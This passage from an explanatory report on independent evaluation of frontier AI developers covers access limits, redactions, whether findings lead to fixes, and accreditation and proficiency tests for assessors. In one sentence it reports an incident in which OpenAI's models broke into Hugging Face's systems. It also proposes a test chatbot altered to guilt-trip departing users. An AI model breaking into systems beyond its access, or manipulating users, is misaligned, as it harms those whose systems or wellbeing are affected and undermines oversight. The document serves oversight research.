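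| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the removed material | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot with Transluce appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

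Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### Access, evidence and confidentiality

The title of a Brookings publication, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), sums up one worry about these arrangements. An evaluator may spend months in a developer's offices and read every document, but readers learn little if the report states only that the evaluator was satisfied. They need to know what the evaluator looked for, what would have counted as a failure, and what the evaluator found.

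*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest case for publishing the evidence behind an assessment. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that developers' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She says outsiders should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Developers could then copy one another's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some material has to stay private, and the Hugging Face report described its methods but left out the prompts.

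METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), fell far short of this. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the kind of question that Cotra wants them to judge for themselves. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

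Companies have reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said the redactions in METR's report were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks that AI development is already moving too fast. But a reader can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. An outside body with no stake in the company could read the full version and confirm the reason for each redaction, which would be a stronger check than review by a committee of the company's own foundation.

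Technology may also reduce the conflict. Google DeepMind has tried running "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In principle, an evaluator can run questions on a model this way without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model. This would suit a test with fixed questions, but not an investigation in which the evaluator has to read internal documents and follow up on anything odd.

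In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the legal journal *Just Security*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The arrangement is voluntary and the company can redact, so the answer will depend partly on what happens after a finding that Anthropic dislikes. An outsider could start by checking whether the evaluators keep their access afterwards.

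The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, is more concerned with what outside assessors study. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed what employers do.

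The autumn arrangements partly support this warning. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and METR's report on Anthropic concerned the pace of research. These are serious subjects, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, or the mother of a teenager dependent on a chatbot, would learn nothing from either. Evaluators of social harms also need different access, because a company's records of who uses its chatbot at two in the morning would be more useful to them than its source code.

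### When an accurate finding changes nothing

In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors of what happens after outsiders report a problem. It covers 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer which indicated a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

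They then searched public records for responses. A company's response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had publicly linked it to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no proportionate response of this kind. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

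The 86% is the share of findings without a *documented* response, and companies may have ignored far fewer. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid advertising the weakness, or replace the model before the report appears. A company may also credit an outside report for a change it had already planned, which would make outside reports look more influential than they were. The selection of findings also depends on developers' own frameworks, which could easily leave out emotional dependence.

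Even so, the study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a warning had any effect. One likely reason is that nobody has to reply to it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. In civil aviation, for example, organisations must report safety occurrences and share the information. The paper also notes that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

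A finding may also be accurate but come too late to be useful for the decision. If the company opens the app to teenagers in March and learns in May that evening notifications double the rate of dependence, the assessment can still lead to a fix but can't affect the launch.

To measure whether an assessment changed a decision, the company could write down, before it sees the results, what it plans to do (for example, "open the app in March with notifications on") and which results would change that plan. Afterwards, it would record its final decision and the reason for it. If the company changed the product, the assessor would test it to see whether the fix worked. An assessment that leaves the plan unchanged hasn't necessarily failed, because the plan may have been right.

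A regulator that has assessed many products can estimate how failing an assessment affects whether makers change their products. Suppose 20 products fail and their makers change the relevant feature in 12 of them (60%). Another 30 products pass, but their makers still change the same feature in 9 (30%), because companies often update their products. The difference of 30 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect than the 60%, although with so few products the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 57 points. Some makers of failed products may already have known about the fault and planned to fix it, which is another reason to have makers record their plans first.

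### Accreditation and proficiency tests

Someone who gets a blood test rarely asks to see the laboratory's methods, because an accreditation body has already inspected the laboratory against a standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories or ISO 15189 for medical ones. Inspectors check whether staff are competent, whether equipment is calibrated, and whether the laboratory has evidence that its methods work. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in blood is not automatically accredited for drug tests.

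Inspection alone has the same weakness as compliance with a framework, so laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the correct values. A common score is:

z = (reported value − correct value) / σ

Here σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong. American rules require medical laboratories to handle these samples like patients' samples and forbid them to compare results with other laboratories before the deadline. Otherwise the test would measure how well laboratories perform when they know someone is checking.

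AI assessors have no established proficiency test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside scrutiny of AI is less rigorous than that of consumer products, company accounts or food. The joint exercises between government institutes resemble a proficiency test, but the organisers didn't know what score each model should get.

For some harms, an organiser could create a test with a known answer. For example, the organiser could take a chatbot that lets users leave politely and add a program that replaces its replies to a random 6% of goodbyes with ones that make the user feel guilty. Twenty assessors would receive the altered and unaltered versions without being told which was which, and estimate how often each version did this. If σ is 1 percentage point, an assessor who reports 5.2% for the altered version gets a z of −0.8 and passes, while one who reports 10% gets a z of 4.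 An assessor who reports 6% for the unaltered version has raised a false alarm.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so passing would show only a minimum level of skill. They also can't test whether an assessor can predict harm to people, because it would be wrong to make teenagers dependent on a product to create a reference sample. To test this, organisers could use completed trials whose results are still secret. Each assessor would get the product and a description of the participants at the start of the trial, then estimate how many were harmed.

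A scheme that accredits assessors by testing them on cases would need a steady supply of new cases, because old ones would leak, and an organiser that neither the developers nor the assessors control. It would also need funding, perhaps from a fee on every developer that has to obtain an assessment. Assessors should be accredited for particular harms, just as laboratories are accredited for particular tests. An assessor that is excellent at finding security flaws would have to pass a separate test before a company could cite its opinion on whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 14-year-old.
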